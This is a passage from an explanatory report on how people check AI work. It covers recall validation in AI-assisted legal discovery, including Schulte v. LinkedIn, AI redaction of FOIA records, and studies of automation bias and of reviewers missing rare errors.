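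Keeling and Mangum also contributed to a June 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave, which ACEDS quotes at length. The paper compared aiR with Relativity's continuous-learning tool in a complex federal regulatory matter where few documents were relevant. A sample of the continuous-learning tool's discard set contained no relevant documents, so the tool reported 100% recall. An expert's blind review of a random sample of the whole collection then put the workflow's recall at 64%. Contract reviewers had opened the relevant documents that the workflow missed and marked them irrelevant.

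The gap between 100% and 64% is much better evidence about how to check a search than about which software to buy. The working paper attributes the 64% to the combined work of the contract reviewers, the vendor's quality control and the calibration process, so it is poor evidence that the older software is worse at finding documents. Someone defending TAR could fairly say that better reviewers would have raised the figure, and a supporter of generative AI could answer that removing the least reliable step is a good reason to switch, and that clients will go on hiring contract reviewers. One matter can't settle this, particularly one with few relevant documents, where estimates of recall are least certain.

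### What American courts ask of the searching party

No federal rule sets a minimum recall. Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain material that is relevant, not privileged and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, the parties' resources and access to the information, the importance of the discovery to the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Courts expect a search to be reasonable but don't require it to be perfect. Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common belief that a review is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. A patent case that depends on a few engineering documents may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. In the employment dispute, reading 38,500 documents just to measure recall would be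 disproportionate.

Rule 26(g) also requires a lawyer to sign the response, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it complies with the rules and isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. The rule has never required the lawyer to read every document, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out. When a model makes the decisions, a reasonable inquiry largely means writing a good prompt, sampling properly and keeping the results. A lawyer who signs without being able to explain any of these is in much the same position as the nurse who approved a Somali page she couldn't read.

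Privileged documents, such as a client's confidential emails to its lawyer, need a separate check because a document can be highly relevant and still exempt from disclosure. If software fails to flag one and the company hands it over, Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence preserves the privilege as long as the disclosure was inadvertent and the company took reasonable steps to prevent it and to correct it promptly. A company that ran an untested privilege filter and read none of the results might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. Under Rule 502(d), the court can instead order that disclosure connected with the case doesn't waive privilege, and the Cerebras protocol protects inadvertent disclosures in this way. Once the company gives notice of the mistake, Civil Rule 26(b)(5)(B) requires the other side to return, set aside or destroy the document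 promptly. Opposing lawyers who have already read the document will still know what it says, so the company needs to check for privileged documents before disclosure even though it has a right to recover them.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

Winston Taylor's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) observed at the start of the year that no authority had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. On 30 June, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the Northern District of California ruled on a dispute about this kind of review. LinkedIn Premium subscribers had sued the company, alleging that it monopolised professional networking and overcharged them. LinkedIn planned to apply 25 search strings to the files of 19 employees, then have aiR, a generative AI tool, sort the 204,444 documents that remained.

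An order already governed how the parties would exchange electronic documents. It required each side to disclose whether it would use TAR to filter out irrelevant ones. LinkedIn did so in May, and when the plaintiffs asked for more, it explained that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions, and that people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs then made three demands, and the judge refused them all:

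- **Stop filtering with search strings before the AI review.** Courts had long allowed lawyers to do this before older forms of TAR, and the plaintiffs had not shown that any particular string was too narrow.
- **Run aiR on all 19 employees' complete files.** Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and the whole set would have run to several terabytes, so the judge considered this disproportionate.
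- **Disclose elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers.** The existing order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR. Beyond that, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched, which courts disfavour unless the requesting party shows a specific deficiency.

The plaintiffs had offered only the size of the review population as evidence of a deficiency. Beeler held that the number of documents alone did not justify the request, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026).

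Andrew Peck, the former judge whose 2012 *Da Silva Moore* opinion was the first to approve TAR, and his colleague Reema Holz call this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI making the final decision. That is fair if "accept" means that the court let LinkedIn go ahead. But as their firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, none of the plaintiffs' requests challenged the use of aiR itself. The court didn't decide whether aiR was accurate enough, and it had no recall figure to base a decision on. The order also doesn't bind other courts.

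The ruling on search strings may affect what the plaintiffs receive more than the ruling on metrics does. Each filter misses some relevant documents, and the losses compound. If the strings catch 50% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%. A sample of the documents aiR discarded would not include any that the strings had already removed. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) addresses this with separate procedures for validating the search terms and the review. In *Schulte*, the judge told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the parties could not agree on specific changes. By early August, ComplexDiscovery had seen no sign in legal commentary of a further order about the strings.

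The English position is more cautious. In December 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*, according to ComplexDiscovery. It accepted AI that supplements human review under rigorous checks, but doubted that language-model tools could handle the complexity of that case. LinkedIn's workflow, in which people checked only samples, relied on AI more than this.

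### Should the other side see the numbers?

The strongest argument for disclosure is that *Schulte* requires the plaintiffs to point to a specific gap before they can see LinkedIn's elusion estimate, which may be the best evidence that a gap exists. ComplexDiscovery calls this an asymmetry.

A requesting party has other ways to find gaps. ACEDS suggests looking for months in which a busy executive apparently sent no email, attachments that a message mentions but the production lacks, and people who appear in important conversations but whose files nobody searched. AI can make these comparisons much cheaper than they used to be. They work well for finding a missing attachment, but much less well for finding a conversation that left no trace in the documents the plaintiffs received, so both the search and the audit might miss the executives on "the golf trip."

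There are also good reasons to restrict disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) supports the ruling because the process of choosing, testing and applying a predictive tool is the same whether or not the tool uses generative AI. If every litigant could audit the other side's search, parties would spend money arguing about searches instead of the case. Ahmadia and colleagues add that a prompt may reveal the lawyers' analysis of their own case, which the work-product rule normally protects from opponents.

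This last reason is much stronger for prompts than for results. The other side can learn what worries the defence from a prompt such as "Find emails in which our sales director appears to admit the discount was a sham", but not from a result such as "Estimated recall 78%, range 74% to 82%". Ahmadia and colleagues consider overall figures suitable for disclosure but would protect the prompts and the detailed error analysis. Disclosing a recall estimate also takes little work if the company has already made one, and a company that hasn't should have some other way to explain why its search was reasonable. It seems a fair compromise to require the searching party to disclose its recall with a range, the sample sizes and whether the checkers worked blind.

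Some courts have required more than *Schulte* did. According to ACEDS, the court in the *Uber* passenger assault litigation rejected a proposal to validate TAR with an elusion sample alone and ordered stratified samples. The court in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation did the same in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Singh was reluctant to impose the requesting party's methods but found the defendant had not shown that its own was reasonable.

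These decisions conflict with *Schulte* less than they appear to. In *Insulin Pricing*, both sides agreed that there had to be a validation process but disagreed about its design. In *Schulte*, the parties' order didn't mention validation, and the plaintiffs asked for it late. A 2025 ruling by another judge in the same district, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, suggests that timing matters. The parties were still arguing over the terms of their protocol when the court said the protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures", according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific*.

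Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises parties to negotiate disclosure at the start. The Cerebras parties agreed to share much of what the *Schulte* plaintiffs failed to obtain, including elusion rates and prompts. Under their agreement, if a party filters documents with search strings before the AI review, the requesting party can sample what the strings removed. The advice is practical, but it favours parties with good lawyers and something to offer in return. An individual suing a large employer may have neither. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law after *Schulte* as reassuring for producing parties "for now", and a case with a well-documented gap could still change it.

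### Searches under FOIA

FOIA requires a federal agency answering a public-records request to make reasonable efforts to search for the records. It defines a search as reviewing records "manually or by automated means", so the statute doesn't prevent the agency from using AI. In *Weisberg v. Department of Justice*, the federal appeals court in Washington judged the adequacy of a search by whether the agency's method was reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents. A requester doesn't win merely by showing that another record might exist, although strong evidence that the agency overlooked something can count against the search.

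FOIA also differs from *Schulte* in who has the burden of proof. If the requester sues, the agency has to show that its search was adequate, usually in a sworn declaration by an official who explains which files staff searched and how. Courts presume the official is acting in good faith, but they can reject a declaration that is too vague. So a requester can learn something about the search without first finding a gap in it.

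The test developed around searches that are easy to describe. A judge who reads that an agency searched three offices' email for "pipeline" and "permit" can see that it should have tried "licence" too. A declaration that software tagged documents based on reviewers' past decisions, as the Customs and Border Protection feature does, would give the judge much less to assess. For a prompted search, the agency could at least quote the prompt and identify the collection. Neither FOIA nor *Weisberg* sets a recall target or requires agencies to sample the discard set, but an agency that had such a sample checked blind could give the judge an estimate of how many records the software had missed.

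## What must a person check before an AI-redacted document is released?

Redaction takes four steps, and a person has to check each of them. Someone must find the sensitive text, decide whether the law allows the agency to withhold it, delete it permanently from the file, and open the finished file before it is released. Redaction software tends to merge these steps. It highlights a phone number, suggests a legal ground for withholding it and, when the reviewer clicks "approve", covers it with a black box. The reviewer may be right about the law and still release a file in which anyone can copy the number from under the box.

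### One email, four decisions

Suppose that a journalist uses FOIA to ask a federal safety agency for its records on a chemical plant. They include this email from an inspector to her manager:

> The plant failed two of five valve tests on 3 March. I would fine them rather than close the site, though legal may disagree. The night-shift supervisor who tipped us off says someone altered the logs. Her mobile is 202-555-0142.

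| Text | What software can recognise | What a person has to find out | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "202-555-0142" | A phone number, from its format | Whose number it is, and who is asking | Withhold |
| "failed two of five valve tests" | A statement about the plant | Whether this fact can stand apart from the advice | Release |
| "I would fine them rather than close the site" | A recommendation | Whether the agency had decided yet, and what harm release would do | Depends on the answers |
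| "The night-shift supervisor who tipped us off" | A job title | How many people fit the description, and whether she spoke in confidence | Withhold if it identifies her |

The phone number is easy to judge, because Exemption 6, which covers unwarranted invasions of personal privacy, will usually justify withholding it. A Social Security number is easier still, because almost nobody except its owner has a claim to see it. But finding the number still doesn't settle whether the agency may withhold it. If the supervisor asked for records about herself, the agency would have no reason to hide her own number from her.

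The inspector's recommendation has no fixed format that software could match. Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal deliberations so that officials can give frank advice before a decision. Whether it covers this sentence depends on facts that aren't in the email. The advice must come before the decision, and the agency generally loses the exemption if it later adopts the inspector's reasoning as its official explanation. Software that processes only the email can't take into account what the agency decided in April.

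Since 2016, FOIA has allowed an agency to withhold exempt text only if it foresees that release would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that inspectors would stop putting candid advice in writing if the agency released it while a case was open. That would be much harder to conclude about two officials debating the colour of a leaflet, although their emails are deliberations too. The reviewer has to predict how colleagues will behave, which is very different from recognising a nine-digit number. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington held that generic statements about discouraging frank discussion don't meet this test.

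According to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Agency Chief FOIA Officer Reports for 2025*, 63 of 75 agencies tell requesters in their response letters that they considered harm, and the Department wants the others to do the same. But an office can put the same sentence in every letter, so it is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

The supervisor is hard to protect because the email describes her by her job instead of naming her. If the plant has one night-shift supervisor, its owner will know who reported the problem. If it has 20, the description reveals much less. Exemption 7(D) protects confidential sources in law-enforcement records, but a reviewer can't apply it properly without knowing something about the plant. The reviewer also has to consider the other documents in the release. One might say that the informant started work in May, and another might list everyone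 hired that month, yet each would look harmless to someone who saw only that page.

Even a complete deletion can leave clues. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, cites a program called RedactBuster that inferred, with 98.5% accuracy, what type of information had been redacted. Knowing that a box hides a name doesn't reveal the name, but it could help someone who already has a short list of possible names.

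### Too much black is also a mistake

FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The reviewer therefore can't withhold the whole email because one sentence is exempt. Under Exemption 5, agencies generally have to release facts unless these are so entangled with the advice that they would reveal it. If the reviewer decides that the recommendation is exempt and that the job title identifies the supervisor, the released email might look like this:

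> The plant failed two of five valve tests on 3 March. [Exemption 5] [Exemption 7(D)] says someone altered the logs. Her mobile is [Exemption 6].

A careful reviewer would notice that "Her" is still there. If only one of the plant's supervisors is a woman, that word identifies her. The reviewer should also ask who could have known about the logs. If only one person could have, the rest of that sentence may have to be redacted as well, but the valve tests can stay.

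The reviewer must also check that each deletion is labeled with the right exemption. FOIA normally requires the agency to show at each deletion how much it removed and which exemption it used, so that the requester can decide whether to appeal. If the software cites Exemption 6 because a passage contains a name, but the real reason for withholding it is that it records a deliberation, the requester will argue against the wrong exemption. Even a correct label may explain little. The FOIA Advisory Committee (2024), a group of officials and requesters that advises the National Archives, recommended that agencies describe their use of the deliberations exemption more specifically.

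A leaked name is usually worse than an unnecessary redaction, because the agency can restore redacted text on appeal but can't take back a name. So it makes sense to set the software to mark too much, as long as a person removes the surplus. But when an officer is unsure about a suggestion, accepting it is safer for her, because she may lose her job if she exposes an informant and will probably never hear about it if she needlessly hides a valve test.

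Software can learn the same habit, as Kunkler warned about the DHS tool. Adam Marshall, the lawyer who litigates for journalists, shares her concern. In MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA*, he said tools can be very efficient at jobs such as finding every phone number, but AI shouldn't decide redactions that require an understanding of context. Before training software on its old decisions, an agency should have someone check whether those decisions were right, particularly the ones that requesters overturned on appeal.

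### What a 99% detection rate leaves behind

A reviewer who checks only the software's suggestions can reject the bad ones but can't find what the software missed. For that, she has to read the unmarked text. She might be tempted to skip it if the software rarely misses anything, but small miss rates add up. Suppose that the software catches each identifier with 99% probability, independently of the others, and that a document contains 50 identifiers:

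- probability that it catches all 50 = 0.99^50 = about 60%
- probability that it misses at least one = about 40%

If an agency released 1,000 such documents without reading them, about 400 would expose something. If a human reader caught nine in ten of the identifiers that the software missed, about 95% of the documents would be clean. For the software alone to leave 99% of the documents clean, it would have to catch 99.98% of identifiers.

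Redaction software's mistakes are rarely independent. If a document contains the same surname 50 times, the software may well catch every instance or miss every one. It can also miss just one, in a misspelling or a handwritten note, and the reader may then be able to work out what is under the other 49 boxes. Once a reviewer has decided to withhold a name, she should search the entire release for it, including nicknames, initials and email addresses.

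The 99% in this example may also be too high. Chen cites an evaluation of four open-source tools for removing identifying details from Australian doctors' notes. The best found 67% of the details, and the evaluators considered none of the tools suitable for immediate use. At that rate, a note with only five identifiers would be fully redacted about one time in seven. Researchers and vendors have reported 97% or 98% for other systems, but Chen objects that they typically test on prepared datasets, not on government files in which people disagree about what is sensitive. Clinical notes also differ from FOIA records, so an agency can't infer from any of these figures how a tool will perform on its own files.

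A tool's average error rate can hide differences between groups. Chen also cites research showing that commercial and open-source tools made more errors on names associated with Black and with Asian or Pacific Islander people. If an immigration agency tested its software mostly on names like Smith and Miller, it would underestimate the error rate, and the software might then leave asylum seekers' names unredacted.

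### The State Department's cables

The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) gives unusually detailed figures for a related task, the required review of classified diplomatic cables for release after 25 years. The department trained a model on past human decisions to score each cable from 0 to 1. The model declassified cables that scored below 0.01, exempted those above 0.90, and left the rest to people. The department then compared the model's decisions on cables from 1997 with those of human reviewers.

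| Model's decision | Cables | Same as the human decision | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 (0.7%) |
| Exempt | 883 | 719 | 164 (18.6%) |
| Leave to a person | 28,433 | – | – |

The department reported that the model was 98.97% accurate, compared with 96.53% for declassifying everything. This comparison overstates the model's advantage because the 98.97% covers only the 49,590 cables on which the model made a decision, while the 96.53% appears to cover all 78,023. On those 49,590 cables, declassifying everything would have matched the human decisions 97.85% of the time, so the model's advantage was 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.4.

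Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most, because so few cables are sensitive. Human reviewers had exempted 1,065 of the cables that the model decided, and it would have declassified 346 of these, nearly a third. Leaving the uncertain cables to people helped considerably, since most exempt cables were in that group. Even so, if the department had released the model's 48,707 cables without further checks, it would have declassified about one in eight of that year's exempt cables. The department did plan further checks, including a separate search for highly sensitive material.

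Some of these differences may have been human mistakes, so the override rate alone doesn't show how often the model was wrong. Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a check of the model's decisions on cables from 1998. Reviewers agreed with the model on 99.9% of the 1,587 declassified cables they looked at and 86.9% of the 1,427 exempted ones. In a second check, of 405 exempted cables, agreement was only 58.1%, although the department had expected 85%. The slides attribute this to a misinterpretation of the declassification guidance, and report that reinforcing the policy with the reviewers solved the problem.

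The department says that manual review of a year's cables takes a full year, while the model assigns its decisions in 20 to 30 minutes. But the model sorts whole cables, so a FOIA officer must still go through each "exempt" cable for paragraphs that the agency can release. The presentation lists automatic redaction as a future step, so its figures don't measure how well a model would redact.

### Removing the text and opening the file

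Covered text and deleted text look identical on screen. When someone draws a black rectangle over text in a PDF, the text may stay in the file underneath, where a reader can copy it. Scanned pages have a similar problem because scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make the page searchable, and a box drawn on the image leaves that layer intact.

Sensitive text can also be in places the reviewer doesn't see on the page, such as comments, tracked changes, attachments, hidden spreadsheet columns and the author's name in the file's properties. A file name such as "Complaint by J Alvarez.pdf" can also reveal someone's identity. The person preparing the release therefore has to use a function that deletes the text instead of covering it, remove the hidden data, and save the document as a new file.

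A later step can undo the redactions. The City of Beaufort in South Carolina accidentally released 9,000 unredacted pages because combining PDF files had reversed the redactions, according to *FOIA Without Fear*, a web page by iDox.ai, a software company that presents the case as a reason to buy AI redaction. Better detection would not have helped, because the staff had already found the sensitive text and someone needed to open the combined file before sending it.

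That last check takes a few minutes for an ordinary release:

1. Open the exact file that will go out, preferably in a different program from the one that made the redactions.
2. Search it for several of the names and numbers that the agency withheld.
3. Select all the text, paste it into a blank document and look for anything that should be gone.
4. Look at the file's properties, comments and attachments, and at any hidden rows or sheets.
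5. Compare the number of pages with the approved version.

A text search won't find a name that appears only in an image, so someone also has to look at scanned pages and photographs. If anyone merges, converts or compresses the file afterwards, the whole check must be repeated. None of this requires legal training, and software can do much of it. It may be best to give the job to a colleague who didn't make the redactions and has a list of what should be missing.

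### Who is there to do the checking?

Few organisations seem to use AI for redaction yet, though the available figures are rough. In *Assessing Freedom of Information Act Compliance* (2025), OGIS, part of the National Archives, says that 50 of 269 federal agencies (18.6%) reported using AI or machine learning in "FOIA processing". But the survey question was about organising records to help staff search for them, so the number of agencies that use AI to redact could be much lower. OGIS encourages agencies to explore these tools, but warns that they are no substitute for a FOIA professional's judgement on exemptions and foreseeable harm.

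In the UK, Chen sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 public authorities in October 2024 and received 30 usable replies. Only one authority reported using AI for redaction. It was still introducing a product called Smartbox.ai, which proposes redactions for staff to review. Fifteen of the 30 said they held no information on redaction policies, and 13 of these were universities. Only six reported any training.

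Chen chose the authorities deliberately and only four of the ten government bodies replied, so these shares may not hold for the British public sector as a whole. An authority without its own policy may still redact carefully. Queen Mary University of London, for example, said it follows the ICO's guidelines. But a reviewer needs a standard for checking the software's suggestions, and without a written one, two reviewers may treat the same job title differently.

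American offices have rules but are short of staff. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* shows that requests rose by 13.7% in fiscal 2025. If the 16% fall in staff that OGIS counted was typical across the government, each remaining employee had about 35% more new requests. The cuts were uneven. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (OGIS, 2026) lists losses of 54% at the Department of Education, 36% at Veterans Affairs, 30% at Homeland Security and 26% at the State Department. Homeland Security is relying on its employees to review the cases its AI handles.

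Backlogs at the 25 departments and agencies that OGIS examined grew by 27%. Blutstein (2026) reports in *FOIA News* that the Department of Education's backlog grew from 2,485 requests to 4,570. The department counted 3,916 requests as processed, but requesters had withdrawn 1,508 of those. NOTUS reports in *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* that the State Department's backlog rose from over 21,000 requests to over 27,000.

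The FOIA Advisory Committee's draft *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a government-wide hiring freeze in January 2025, layoffs and resignations that spring and summer, and a six-week shutdown in the autumn. In early 2026 the committee held focus groups with 52 FOIA professionals and surveyed 193. It summarized their responses by saying that "FOIA professionals are drowning." They asked for more staff and better technology, and the committee wants Congress to require agencies to fund FOIA work properly.

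Reading everything slowly is not a good solution either, because protecting every phone number this way can keep nearly all the records closed for decades. Baron and Wilczek (2026) point out in *FOIA's Future* that the public can see less than 1% of the 634 million White House emails that the National Archives holds. One of the main reasons is that archivists check by hand for personal information and other exempt material. Under the current default, emails from George W. Bush's administration that contain personal information won't all be open until 2084.

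### Approving every suggestion with one click

For offices under this kind of pressure, *FOIA Without Fear* advertises "one-click batch approval", which lets a reviewer accept all of the software's suggested redactions at once. The product can also show the original and redacted versions side by side, and it records who approved each redaction and why. A conscientious reviewer could compare the versions before approving, but one with 40 other requests waiting could approve 400 redactions without opening the document, and the log would still list her as the approver.

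That would be nominal review, and it would fail in two ways. She would have accepted any unnecessary redactions, so the valve tests might be removed along with the phone number. She would also have done nothing about the text the software left unmarked, such as "The night-shift supervisor who tipped us off".

Batch approval is still reasonable when the suggestions are simple and the agency has tested them well. Suppose a release contains 400 copies of a payroll form, each with an employee's Social Security number in the same field. Making the reviewer approve each number separately wouldn't protect anybody better, and by the end she would probably be clicking without looking. It is more sensible to show her all 400 matches in one list. She might notice that three are really invoice numbers, remove those, and approve the other 397 together. She can spend the time saved on emails that need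 judgement.

This works because every item in the batch has the same recognisable format and the same legal answer. The agency also needs to have tested the software on similar forms and counted both the numbers it missed and those it marked wrongly. Forms filled in by hand, or with the number in the wrong field, may need a separate test.

Redaction software can require different levels of review for different kinds of redaction. It could offer batch approval for one category at a time, such as Social Security numbers, and only after the reviewer has opened the list of matches. For suggested redactions under Exemption 5, it could require the reviewer to decide each one individually and write a sentence on what harm the release would cause. An "approve all" button that covers both kinds saves the most time on the Exemption 5 redactions, which need the most thought.

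## How often do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers who do read the AI's work still miss many of its errors. When researchers planted mistakes in AI output, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of them in one experiment, and education experts caught 44% in another. Automation bias explains part of this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, says this bias leads people both to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. A FOIA officer makes the first kind of error by accepting a needless redaction, and the second by missing a name that the software left unmarked.

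### Reviewing what AI has written

In one of the experiments closest to document work, Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians missed most of the errors planted in the messages and noticed omissions about as often as factual mistakes, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so they often missed even large errors. After seeing the AI's ratings, they revised their own at similar rates whether the AI was wrong (21%) or right (17%), so a count of revisions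 would have been a poor guide to which errors they had noticed.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 Americans checked carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct wrong figures as well as flag them accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. The participants were paid online workers who checked ten figures each. Professionals might do better, but they also have more to check.

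Two other trials tested physicians who used a language model as an adviser. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. They averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. The gap was probably larger on the three flawed cases, because the averages also include three cases in which both groups received good advice.

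Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one when they thought a source supported the AI. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support in the sources. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already believed the AI's answer. But the result still matters for lawyers, because AI search tools also quote passages to justify their decisions. A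 lawyer who reads only the quoted sentence may accept a document that the next paragraph shows to be irrelevant.

### How far do studies of medical images apply?

Much of the research on automation bias uses medical scans and slides. Researchers in Beijing had 40 clinicians diagnose 200 knee scans with and without AI, in random order and two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The clinicians still made 290 errors with AI, and the researchers attributed 132 of them (45.5%) to automation bias. In each of those cases, the clinician was right without the AI but followed its wrong diagnosis when using it.

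The 45.5% overstates the problem, because the AI had removed most of the other errors. Without the AI, the clinicians made about 1,000 errors in the same 8,000 readings, and the 132 cases are only 1.7% of all readings. The most useful measure of a reviewer is how often they give up a right answer when the AI is wrong. The clinicians did so in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right alone. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so a manager won't learn much about automation bias by asking reviewers whether they have it.

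Other studies give very different rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while good advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

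A reviewer checking AI redactions faces much the same problem as a radiologist whose software has failed to mark a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists in one study found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly left them unmarked. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. A FOIA officer would probably read unmarked paragraphs less closely too, although the study didn't test that.

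The tendency to defer probably carries over from images to documents, but the percentages don't. A clinician reading a knee scan takes about ten seconds to choose between four answers, whereas a translator has to check hundreds of sentences, each of which could be wrong in many ways. But the translator can often prove an error by pointing to the original, while a radiologist may have to wait for a biopsy. People might also trust fluent writing more than a coloured box on a scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

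Post-editing experiments are closer to translation work, but their results also depend on the language and the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An organisation that wants to know how many errors its reviewers catch therefore has to measure this on its own documents.

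### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experienced searchers are also affected. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

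One cause is habit. Someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row begins to give that answer too quickly. Another cause is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for rare or common targets, and attributed most of the misses to this drift.

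Better AI can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. A translator who has found no errors in the last 300 sentences has less reason to stay alert than one who corrects every third sentence, and may skim the sentence where the engine dropped the word "stop". This is an inference from experiments with pictures. Comparing two texts line by line may hold attention better than searching an X-ray for a knife, or it may be even more tedious.

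The final result is still much better when the AI makes fewer errors, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. In a set of 1,000 images, a reader who misses 7% of 500 targets overlooks 35, while one who misses 30% of ten targets overlooks three. But the reviewer contributes less to the result when errors are rare. An office that measured its reviewers' catch rate at 93% can't assume that it is still 93% after buying a better engine.

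A second reviewer may help less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors independently, only 9% get past both. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who work under similar conditions, with similarly rare targets, can make the same mistakes. If both reviewers have stopped expecting errors, more than 9% will get past them.

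### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers also change things that were right. Suppose an AI processes 10,000 items and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and corrects them properly, which leaves 80. She also wrongly changes 0.5% of the 9,800 correct items, which adds 49. The total is now 129 errors, down from 200.

Another reviewer catches just as many errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct items. That adds 196 errors, so 276 remain, more than if nobody had reviewed the work.

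| Reviewer | AI's errors | Corrected | Added | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly changes 0.5% of correct items | 200 | 120 | 49 | 129 |
| Wrongly changes 2% of correct items | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| Wrongly changes 0.5%, with a better AI | 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Wrongly changing even a small share of the correct items does a lot of damage because there are so many of them. In this example, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors must wrongly change fewer than about 1.2% of the correct items to reduce the total number of errors.

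In the last row of the table, the AI has improved and makes only 50 errors. The first reviewer is as good as before, but she now removes 30 errors and adds 50. At these rates, her review stops helping once the AI makes fewer than about 83 errors in 10,000 items. If the low-prevalence effect also led her to catch a smaller share of the errors, the result would be worse, although she might make fewer wrong changes too.

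A manager couldn't detect the problem from the override rate. With the original AI, the first reviewer changes 169 items and the second changes 316. A manager who took frequent changes as a sign of careful review would prefer the second reviewer, even though that reviewer makes the output worse.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. If the 120 corrected errors would have exposed informants' names and the 196 added ones are needless redactions, an agency might reasonably accept the second reviewer's work, though requesters would object. If a reviewer changes correct doses in a patient's instructions, even a few such changes are too many. It therefore makes sense to count serious errors separately, both those the reviewer removes and those she introduces.

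### The Epstein files

The Justice Department's release of the Epstein files in January 2026 shows that human review can fail on a huge scale, though none of the reporting cited here attributes the redactions to AI.

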